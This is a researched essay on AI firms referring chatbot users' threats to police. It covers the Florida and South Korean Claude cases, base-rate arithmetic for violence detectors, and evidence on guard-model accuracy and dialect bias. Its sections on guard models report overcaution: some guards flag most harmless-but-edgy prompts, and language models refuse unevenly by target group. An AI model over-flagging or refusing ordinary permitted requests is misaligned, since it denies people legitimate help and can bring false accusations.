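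Prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30 under the Florida law on written threats. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as a second-degree felony, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Booking records list a $10,000 bond. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for November 2. News outlets do not appear to have reported a plea or verdict by early December, so a court has yet to decide publicly whether a message to Claude counts as a threat under this law.

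The South Korean case involved more organizations and ended sooner. On November 24 a man in his 40s told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California and send explosives by courier, according to the Global Times, which cites the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Anthropic gave the message and his user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. They traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. At about 11 a.m. on December 2 they went to his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a tactical unit standing by.

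Officers found no explosives or other hazardous materials. The man said that he had disliked the chatbot's answers, lost his temper and made a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police told the news agency AFP the threat was apparently in jest, and closed the case. The Global Times writes that they had not opened a formal case. The two accounts are consistent if the police ended the matter at the man's home. If his explanation is true, the referral sent armed police to a harmless man because of a joke he made to a chatbot in anger. But his message had a target and a method, and Anthropic's staff could not check whether he had explosives at home.

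The eight days the man was free between the message and the visit are a little more informative. He had time to send a parcel, but no parcel appears in the reports. The San Francisco user had almost four days before Anthropic called the police. Neither delay proves that a user was joking, but both raise the question of how imminent the company thought the danger was.

In two of these cases Anthropic was reporting threats against itself. Its staff know their own buildings and executives, so they may be better at judging such threats, but they would also be the ones hurt if they wrongly dismissed one, which gives them a strong reason to report doubtful cases. Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, sympathised with the company up to a point, because it could face heavy liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also saw AI companies coming under more pressure to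 over-report as they became "more hated," according to remarks to the Standard quoted by Common Dreams.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how typical the three cases are. Boguslaw writes that the company has begun routinely reporting to police departments across the United States. According to a Tom's Hardware story linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the Florida chat was at least the third to reach the police since August, though that count may include other companies' chatbots. Cases also become public more easily when they lead to an arrest or a police operation.

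### Whether people who make threats carry them out

Much of the research on threats concerns letters. In *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Hollywood Celebrities* (1991), the forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz and colleagues studied 214 people who had written such letters, and compared those who later sought a meeting with the celebrity to those who did not. Writers who made threats were neither more nor less likely to seek a meeting. In a companion study of 86 people who wrote to members of the US Congress, those who made threats were less likely to seek an encounter. Dietz and colleagues measured approaches, not attacks, and an approach can come from an admirer. Still, their findings count against treating a threatening letter as a reliable sign that its writer will try to approach the recipient.

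Threats between people who know each other seem to be more serious. *Threats to Kill* (Warren and colleagues, 2008) followed 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for violence, and 19 of the 613 (3%) had committed homicide. Another 16 had killed themselves, so people who threaten others may also be at risk of suicide. These figures can't be applied to everyone who types "I'll kill him," because the police and courts had already picked out the 613 from a much larger number of people who say such things, and many had earlier convictions.

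Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, who advise on managing threats, use the term "intimacy effect" to mean that threats predict violence better when the person making them has a closer relationship with the target. If that holds for chats, a sincere threat against a brother deserves more concern than an equally sincere one against a chief executive. A company's staff may rank them the other way because they have heard of the executive.

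Studies that begin with attackers seem at first to contradict Dietz. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 shooters who had attacked people in public places. It found that 56% had revealed their intention to someone beforehand, which researchers call leakage. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) found leakage in just under half of 170 cases and suggested that for many of these attackers it was a cry for help.

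The disagreement comes partly from whom the researchers studied. Dietz started with people who wrote alarming letters and asked what they did next, while the FBI researchers started with people who shot someone and asked what they had said beforehand. Even if most attackers talk about killing first, most people who talk about killing may never attack anyone, because far more people talk about it than do it.

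Threats also differ from other violent talk in who hears them. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) studied 83 people who had attacked or come close to attacking a public figure since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but many had told relatives, friends or colleagues what they were thinking, or had written it in a journal. Confiding in a friend or a journal is less likely to hinder an attack than warning the target.

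A chatbot can resemble either group of listeners, depending on the threat. A user who tells Claude that he wants to shoot his neighbour is confiding in a third party, which resembles leakage. A user who tells Claude that he will blow up Anthropic may be addressing the target, as the letter writers did. If the older findings apply to chatbots, the threat to the neighbour is more worrying, but researchers would have to follow chatbot users over time to find out whether the findings apply.

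## Why most alarms about rare threats can be false

Far more people write about killing than try to kill, so a violence detector has to find a few dangerous writers among millions of harmless ones. Even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless writers, those false alarms can outnumber the dangerous writers. OpenAI made this point in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about users in mental health crises. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

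### The arithmetic

Take N conversations with a base rate of b. Nb of them are dangerous, and a detector with recall r flags Nbr of those. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and a detector with false positive rate f flags N(1 − b)f of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 100 out of 10 million chatbot conversations are dangerous. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the dangerous conversations and 99,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, would be about 0.09%, even though it would classify about 99% of all conversations correctly.

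The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance of danger roughly 90-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. That is a good reason for someone to read the conversation, but the chance is still much too low to justify calling the police.

Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would still have a precision of only 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about nine in every million harmless conversations.

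The base rate in this example is invented, and nobody has published a reliable one for planned violence in chats. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If danger to others were that common, ten times the rate in the example, the same detector's precision would be about 0.9%. OpenAI referred about 200 cases to the police in a quarter, which suggests that cases it considers serious enough to refer are much rarer, although that figure excludes dangerous people it missed.

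The base rate also depends on whether it counts messages or people. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users, seven times its estimate for messages. A person's chance of a false alarm also grows with use. If every harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless person who held 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a crime novelist might get dozens of flags while someone who asked only for recipes got none.

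### What human review adds

If reviewers then check the flags, upholding 80% of the correct ones and dismissing 99% of the false ones, 72 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones remain, for a precision of about 7%. If they dismiss 99.9% of the false flags, only about 100 of those remain and precision rises to about 42%. Either way, 28 of the 100 dangerous conversations get through, because the detector missed 10 and the reviewers dismissed 18.

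This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that reviewers recognise harmless conversations just as easily when the detector has wrongly flagged them. A reviewer might clear 99% of ordinary chats but a smaller share of the harmless ones the detector flags, because these tend to look dangerous, such as stabbing scenes, deadpan jokes and angry messages about ex-partners. To know how well review works, a company has to measure it on conversations that its detector has already flagged.

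If 5,000 of the false flags are stories so realistic that reviewers clear only half of them, precision falls from 7% to 2%. Reviewers may also defer to the software because they are tired or assume it detected something they missed. If they forward one flag in ten without really reading the conversation, precision drops below 1%.

| What the reviewers do | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision |
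|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Clear 99% of harmless conversations | 72 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| Clear 99.9% of harmless conversations | 72 | about 100 | 42% |
| Clear 99%, but only half of 5,000 realistic stories | 72 | about 3,450 | 2% |
| Clear 99%, but pass on one flag in ten unread | about 74 | about 10,900 | 0.7% |

Reviewers can also develop the opposite habit of dismissing flags too quickly. They see about 1,100 false flags for every correct one, so they may get used to dismissing them. Reading every flag would take about 5,000 hours at three minutes each.

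One experiment suggests that the errors of two screening stages can be far from independent. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard model, which screens what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. It flagged 0.215% of the replies to a set of simple, harmless instructions. A separate reasoning model then reviewed only the flagged replies and cleared about three-quarters of them, which lowered the share to 0.056%. Other guards in the study flagged at most 1.7% of harmless replies of this kind when screening them from scratch, so a reviewer of similar quality with independent errors would have cleared nearly all the false flags. The fraction cleared is imprecise because only 16 flagged replies were left at the end, and people may share fewer of a detector's mistakes than another model does.

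People disagree with one another too. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked five people with research backgrounds in language processing to label 200 texts. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the author had harmful intent 71% of the time on average. When two disagreed, at least one had failed to give the right answer, so on average the annotators must have been wrong or unsure about at least 14% of the texts. The researchers deliberately picked many difficult examples, and trained reviewers would do better on routine flags, though perhaps not on the flags that look most like threats.

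A further stage, such as OpenAI's in-depth investigation before a referral, can raise precision again. If investigators kept 80% of the 72 dangerous cases and cleared 95% of the 1,000 harmless ones, about 58 correct reports and 50 false ones would remain. Slightly more than half the reports would be correct, although more than 99.9% of the original flags were wrong. The company would also have missed 42 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

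### The SITO study

Independent tests of commercial detectors are scarce. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a paid service that screens messages for platforms with young users. The test covered bullying, gambling harm and four kinds of fraud or manipulation. It did not cover violence, so it can show how a detector in commercial use behaves but not how often one wrongly flags a thriller as a threat.

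Tuzhykov built 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmful, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote nearly all of them. The harmless ones were deliberately hard to classify, and included genuine warnings from banks, banter between friends, and copies of harmful messages with the harmful parts removed but most of the wording kept. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled every case without seeing the intended answer. Tuzhykov reviewed the disagreements and some other cases, and discarded 68. A message counted as flagged if the service recommended any action, such as sending it to a moderator.

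On English text, the service flagged 88.6% of the harmful cases and 1.3% of the harmless ones. The last three columns of the table give a cautious estimate of precision if 1%, 5% or 10% of a platform's messages were harmful.

| Category (English) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Recruiting money launderers | 94.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
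| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

The estimates are cautious because Tuzhykov combined the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false positive rate. In three categories the service flagged no harmless English messages, but each had fewer than 120 such messages, so the true rate could still be as high as 3.2%. The effect of the base rate is clearest for social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access. In the test, where half the messages were harmful, 95.7% of the flags were correct. If 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would make only about 18% of the flags correct.

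Even 1% is a thousand times the base rate in the example of 10 million conversations. At the example's base rate, about 0.07% of the alarms from a violence detector with this service's average English error rates would be correct.

Most of the false flags were on legitimate messages that closely resembled harmful ones. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the edited copies and 1.3% of the other legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past harm and unrelated messages. If violence detectors make similar errors, most of their false alarms would involve novelists and people who are venting, and few would involve people writing about unrelated subjects such as gardening. Ordinary traffic contains fewer close resemblances than the test did, so Tuzhykov thinks the figures understate precision on most platforms.

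The service also missed about one harmful English case in nine. Across all languages, it caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from bystanders about ongoing harm. The study did not test the service's special settings for such reports. When Tuzhykov ran the whole test three times on the same version, 3.2% of cases got a different decision in at least one run, so whether a borderline writer is flagged can depend partly on chance.

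Some of these results may overstate how well the service performs. On 54 cases written by a third model, Qwen, recall was only 67.9%, and the service flagged two of the 26 harmless cases. ImproveIT Solutions, which Tuteliq's maker had engaged for the purpose, commissioned and funded the study. The maker supplied free access to the service but, Tuzhykov reports, had no editorial control.

### Language models as moderators and guards

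Many newer detectors are language models rather than lists of forbidden words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether four such models could separate harmful wording from harmful intent. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted words as harmful even when instructed to let them pass. They were much worse at detecting harmful intent than harmful wording. In a sample of 20,000 online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of those with harmful wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% and 25%. The correct answers were based on another model's scores, and the majority of the human annotators agreed with those answers on intent 84% of the time. Even allowing for that, the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to use such models to accuse people of planning violence.

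Guard models have improved on harmless prompts that contain violent words. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard called ARBITER to write down the best innocent reading of a prompt and the best harmful one before choosing between them. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions about killing computer processes, ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts and missed 3% of the unsafe ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an even lower false positive rate for a successor that does much the same reasoning without writing it out.

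Guards can raise far more false alarms on harder prompts. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from a chip company that sells its own guard models, compared four public guards on the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6% of them, two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% and 82.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest rate, but it was also clearly the worst of the four at recognising harmful text. Among the 18 guards that *TRACE* (2026) compared, the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had a much higher rate of false alarms than of missed harm.

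Training a model for a particular job can greatly reduce false alarms. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a general model without this training flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions, while the trained guard flagged one. But the test was small enough that the guard's actual false-alarm rate could be 2%, twice the rate in the example of 10 million conversations.

### Why test results may not carry over to real traffic

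ARBITER's false positive rate was 6.2% on test prompts from the same collection as its training data. Islam and colleagues measured a rate of 38.5% on prompts from another collection, where different people had decided which prompts were harmful. A company that buys a detector based on its published score may therefore see a very different rate among its own users. The rate can also differ between dialects and languages.

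The results in *PGuard* suggest that real traffic can cause more false alarms than a test full of trick questions. Five guards flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of simple instructions, but between 5% and 15% of messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One of them, WildGuard, flagged 1.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test made up of trick questions, and 5.5% of the WildChat messages. The researchers treated those messages as benign, but real users do ask for harmful things, so some of the flags may have been correct.

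The share of alarms that are false also depends on what the test counts as a threat. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) used a model to mark threats in speech from clips, mostly from films, web videos and news. The original definition included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129. The instructions for marking violent intent in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) are more careful and exclude games, fiction, role-play and metaphor. But they include routine violence that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child. A detector could match those labels perfectly and still flag parents whom no company would report as likely attackers.

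Error rates on a company's own traffic can be much lower than on hard tests. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic found that a newer version of its screening system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. That system blocks dangerous answers and does not judge whether a user is violent, so a violence detector might do better or worse. If one matched the 0.05% false positive rate with 90% recall, it would produce about 5,000 false flags in the 10 million conversations, and its precision before review would be about 1.8%.

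### Whether reading whole conversations helps

Single-message tests leave out the earlier messages, which can show that an alarming sentence belongs to a story. A detector that reads the whole conversation could have a much lower false positive rate than these tests suggest and could also catch plans that emerge only gradually.

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier messages more and gave it "safety summaries," short notes on worrying things a user had written in past conversations. It then tested ChatGPT on difficult scenarios where the risk became clear over time. When the risk was to other people, safe responses improved by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across several conversations.

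These figures show that context helps ChatGPT respond to danger it would otherwise have overlooked. OpenAI published no false positive rate, so they don't show how often context makes a harmless writer look dangerous. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is evidence against gross overreaction, but few everyday chats involve writing thrillers. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded a character's threat as the user's own, the mistake could carry over into a novelist's next conversation.

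Tuzhykov's results suggest the opposite. The service caught 87.7% of harm in conversations and 92.7% in single messages, and it flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations but only 1.0% of harmless single messages. The conversations and single messages were different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. A long conversation also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 100 harmless messages had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, almost 10% of such conversations would contain a flag. To do better, the detector must use the rest of the conversation to recognize when an alarming sentence is harmless. A fair test of context would score the same sentences with and without the messages around them.

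The detector would have to improve greatly, but not implausibly. In the example, with reviewers who clear 99% of the flagged harmless conversations, half the remaining flags would be correct if the detector's false positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.07%. At the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for a different task, 59% would be correct. Both figures again assume that the reviewers don't share the detector's mistakes. That assumption may be harder to meet as detectors improve, because a detector that dismisses the easy cases will leave reviewers with only the conversations that would fool most people.

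## Whose words are wrongly flagged more often

A detector's false positive rate is an average, which can hide large differences between groups of users. A detector that flags 1% of all harmless messages might flag 0.9% of those in standard English and 3% of those in a dialect it handles badly. Most research on such differences concerns toxicity classifiers, which score how rude, hateful or abusive text seems. The best-studied dialect is African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, as do some people who aren't Black.

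In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and isn't an insult. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, gave the dialect sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the standard sentence 6%.

### How a dialect comes to look abusive

The problem starts when researchers collect examples to train a classifier. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so a random sample would contain few of them. Many researchers therefore search for tweets containing words from lists of slurs and insults. Some of these words are common in friendly conversation among Black Americans, so the search also returns many harmless tweets in African American English.

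The people who then label the tweets are often paid online workers who see only the text. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may take "his ass" for an insult. In one large collection, 48% of the workers were in Venezuela. According to Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, the collection's creators did not consider whether these workers understood English well enough.

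The classifier then learns to reproduce the labels. If many dialect tweets carry the label "offensive", the dialect's spellings and phrases raise the score even where nothing is rude. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports, for example, that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76 out of 1 but "I can't forget you" at 0.03.

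Words that name a group can have the same effect. Perspective once gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man," because "gay" had often appeared as an insult in its training data. Friendly insults cause similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens use mock rudeness among themselves partly to cope with hostility from others, and the software scored it as toxic.

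### The studies of 2019

In 2019, two research teams measured how much more often tweets in African American English were flagged. Both estimated a tweet's dialect with a statistical model that had learned which words were typical of neighbourhoods with many Black or many white residents.

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on a collection of about 25,000 labelled tweets and another on a collection of about 100,000. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (English typical of white Americans). The second wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

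The figure of 46.3% probably rests on very few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the same data in the same way and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the test tweets in African American English as toxic, which left only 49 that a classifier could wrongly flag. The labels may also be wrong, in which case some flags counted as correct were wrong too.

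Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so they didn't have to guess anyone's race from their words. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. But nobody had labelled these tweets as offensive or not, so the comparison doesn't show how often the classifier was wrong.

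To find out whether the annotators were part of the problem, Sap and colleagues asked online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and its likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. In 42.5% of their ratings of African American English tweets, workers who saw only the text judged that the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1% among workers who saw the likely dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race.

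The drop may overstate how much the workers had misread. The two informed groups were also told that certain words are harmless in African American English, so some workers may simply have applied that rule. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a few lines of explanation changed about a quarter of the "yes" answers, which suggests that many of the original labels reflected what the annotators didn't know.

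Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to one or two collections. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections, then ran all five classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people whose language was typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million by people whose language was typical of white Americans. The table gives one category from each collection.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Flagged in Black-aligned tweets | Flagged in white-aligned tweets | Ratio |
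|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Online workers (25,000 tweets) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A university research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Online workers (92,000 tweets) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The activists' labels produced a gap too, so choosing annotators who care about racism was not enough to prevent it.

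Part of the gap could come from differences in vocabulary, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Among tweets containing "bitch", one classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Like those in the survey comparison, these figures include any tweets that were flagged correctly. Davidson and colleagues had no labels showing which tweets were abusive, so they could not rule out that correct flags explained some of the gap.

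### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier blind to dialect. They trained it against an opponent, a second program that tried to guess the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet. The classifier was trained to minimise

α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

Here H turns a tweet x into a list of numbers. The classifier C uses them to predict the annotators' label y, and the opponent D uses them to estimate the probability that the tweet is in African American English. L measures the error. The first term is small when C's predictions match the annotators' labels, and the second is small when D's estimate is close to 0.5, which means that D can't distinguish the dialect. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

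On the larger collection, this cut false alarms for offensiveness in African American English from 20.9% to 17.7% and lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point. On the smaller collection, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though again there were few tweets to test on. Removing more of the information about dialect eventually made the classifier much worse at recognising abuse, because dialect and abuse were correlated in the labels.

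Correcting the labels worked somewhat better in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, by Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021). They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite dialect tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%.

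Of the methods that left the labels unchanged, the best reached 13.7% by training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for the classifier. But on tweets whose authors had stated their race, the resulting classifier did no better than the original. It flagged African American authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, compared with 1.74 times for the original. Relabelling lowered the ratio to 1.53. Zhou and colleagues warned against using their automatic rewriting in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included little of the dialect, and recommended recruiting annotators who speak it.

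In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) had a classifier trained on African American English make the final decision whenever a general classifier flagged a tweet in that dialect. On one collection, the false positive rate for the dialect fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, but the test contained only about 17 harmless dialect tweets. Halevy and colleagues also read the 17 dialect tweets that their system had supposedly misjudged in one run, and concluded that the annotators had been wrong about six of them. If that is typical, tests that treat the annotators' labels as correct understate how well such methods work.

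### Newer tools and language models

Classifiers newer than those of 2019 still penalize African American English. Resende and colleagues tested three toxicity classifiers and three programs that score text as positive or negative, using tweets, YouTube videos and transcripts of spoken interviews. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English and controlled for grammar and subject matter. Most of the tools gave worse scores to text with more of these expressions, though the effect was weaker in the interviews than online. Even a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased gave "Cant fuhgit you" a toxicity score of 0.53.

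Large language models know far more about dialects than these classifiers do, but they still aren't neutral toward the people who speak them. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for murder, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English speakers.

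This experiment comes closer to false accusation than the toxicity studies do, because the models judged a person rather than a sentence, but the gaps are much smaller than those in the 2019 studies. The newest model tested was GPT-4, which much more capable models have since replaced, so the gap could be quite different today. Models can also refuse unevenly. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) found that nine models asked to make hateful text polite refused disproportionately often when the text attacked a nationality, religion or political group.

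People writing in a second language may be wrongly flagged for a different reason, their choice of words. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven AI-text detectors on essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, largely because learners use a narrower and more predictable vocabulary. That figure doesn't apply to violence detectors, which don't look for predictable text. But learners' mistakes can also make their writing seem more threatening. Someone who writes "I will kill him" when a fluent speaker would write "I could kill him" makes an outburst look like a decision.

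### From offensive words to violent threats

A classifier that is biased in detecting rudeness can still be fair in detecting threats. Much of the bias against African American English comes from swear words and a slur that its speakers have reclaimed, and neither has much to do with whether someone plans an attack. A violence detector that did not count these words would avoid many of the errors reported in the 2019 studies.

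*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared toxicity and threat scores for 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. Both scores came from one model, toxic-bert, which rates each category separately from 0 to 1. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the standard English tweets, a ratio of about 1.9. The average threat scores were 0.0076 and 0.0057, a ratio of about 1.3.

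This suggests a real but smaller penalty for threats. The evidence is weak, because Ghimire inferred the dialect with a statistical model and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The average threat scores are also a poor guide to flags. Both are far below any threshold a company would plausibly use, so wrongful flags depend on how many harmless tweets scored very high, and that number could differ greatly between the two groups even when their averages are close. The harassment category in the table of five classifiers offers a little support, since its labels covered threats along with other serious abuse. Its ratio was 1.4, the lowest in the table, and fell to about 1.1 among tweets containing the same word. But that classifier found only 19% of the harassment in its own test data.

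We can also expect errors about violence in particular, because dialects have their own violent idioms. The British "I could murder a curry," for example, means that the speaker is hungry. In one tweet that Halevy and colleagues reread, a user writing in African American English said, in capitals, that anyone who saw them smiling should know they were either about to kill or in a very bad state. Annotators had labelled the tweet toxic. The researchers disagreed because it was aimed at nobody and mainly described the writer's mood, though they accepted that someone might read it as a threat. This is only one tweet, but a violence detector would have to classify messages like it correctly.

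Research on rap lyrics shows that people can misjudge violent words because of whom they associate with them. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016) gave people identical violent lyrics labelled either rap or country. Those who thought the lyrics were rap found them more offensive and were more inclined to take them literally, which is how a song gets mistaken for a confession or a plan. The experiment tested ordinary readers, not software or trained reviewers. But if a company's reviewers react the same way, they may uphold a flag on a young man's drill verse (drill is a style of rap with often violent lyrics) and dismiss one on a murder ballad.

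### Harm missed in other languages

Software that judges text by its wording can also miss harm when it doesn't know the words. Sabadin and colleagues argue that relying on wording causes both false alarms and missed harm, and that fixing only one can make the other worse. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops the kind of detector their argument favours and whose screening service Tuzhykov tested. They did not test any Tuteliq products, and they published their code and results.

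They tested five systems on hateful and harmless messages in eleven languages. The harmless messages resembled hateful ones. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" contains a word that is also used in attacks. The hateful messages contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows three of the systems: a list of offensive words and two language models trained to screen text.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged / hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
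|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% / 62.9% | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The word list flagged no harmless Hindi messages, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the messages. A company that published only false positive rates could present this as its fairest result. PolyGuard flagged a larger share of harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

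Larger models did not close the gap for Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each system scored hateful messages above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for the smallest language model to 0.81 for the two larger ones, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers who had labelled the same Arabic and Hindi messages did far better, so it was possible to judge them more reliably.

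These numbers describe hate speech, so the test is somewhat unfair to the language models, which were built to screen requests to chatbots. The false positive rates are also high because every harmless message was chosen to be confusing. Small differences between languages mean little because they can arise by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and were tested on 100 messages each, the gap between the best and the worst would still average about nine percentage points. The failures in Arabic and Hindi are much too large to be due to chance.

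Failing to catch harmful content can have grave consequences. A 2018 assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Sabadin and colleagues cite this as a case in which the people in most danger spoke a language that moderation systems handled badly.

The paper proposes training and testing detectors on what a message does, such as threatening someone or demanding secrecy, since people do these things in every language. It shows that five existing systems fall short, but it does not show that this kind of detector would do better. Such a detector would still have to understand the language, and it would need to read more of people's private conversations to identify who was speaking to whom.

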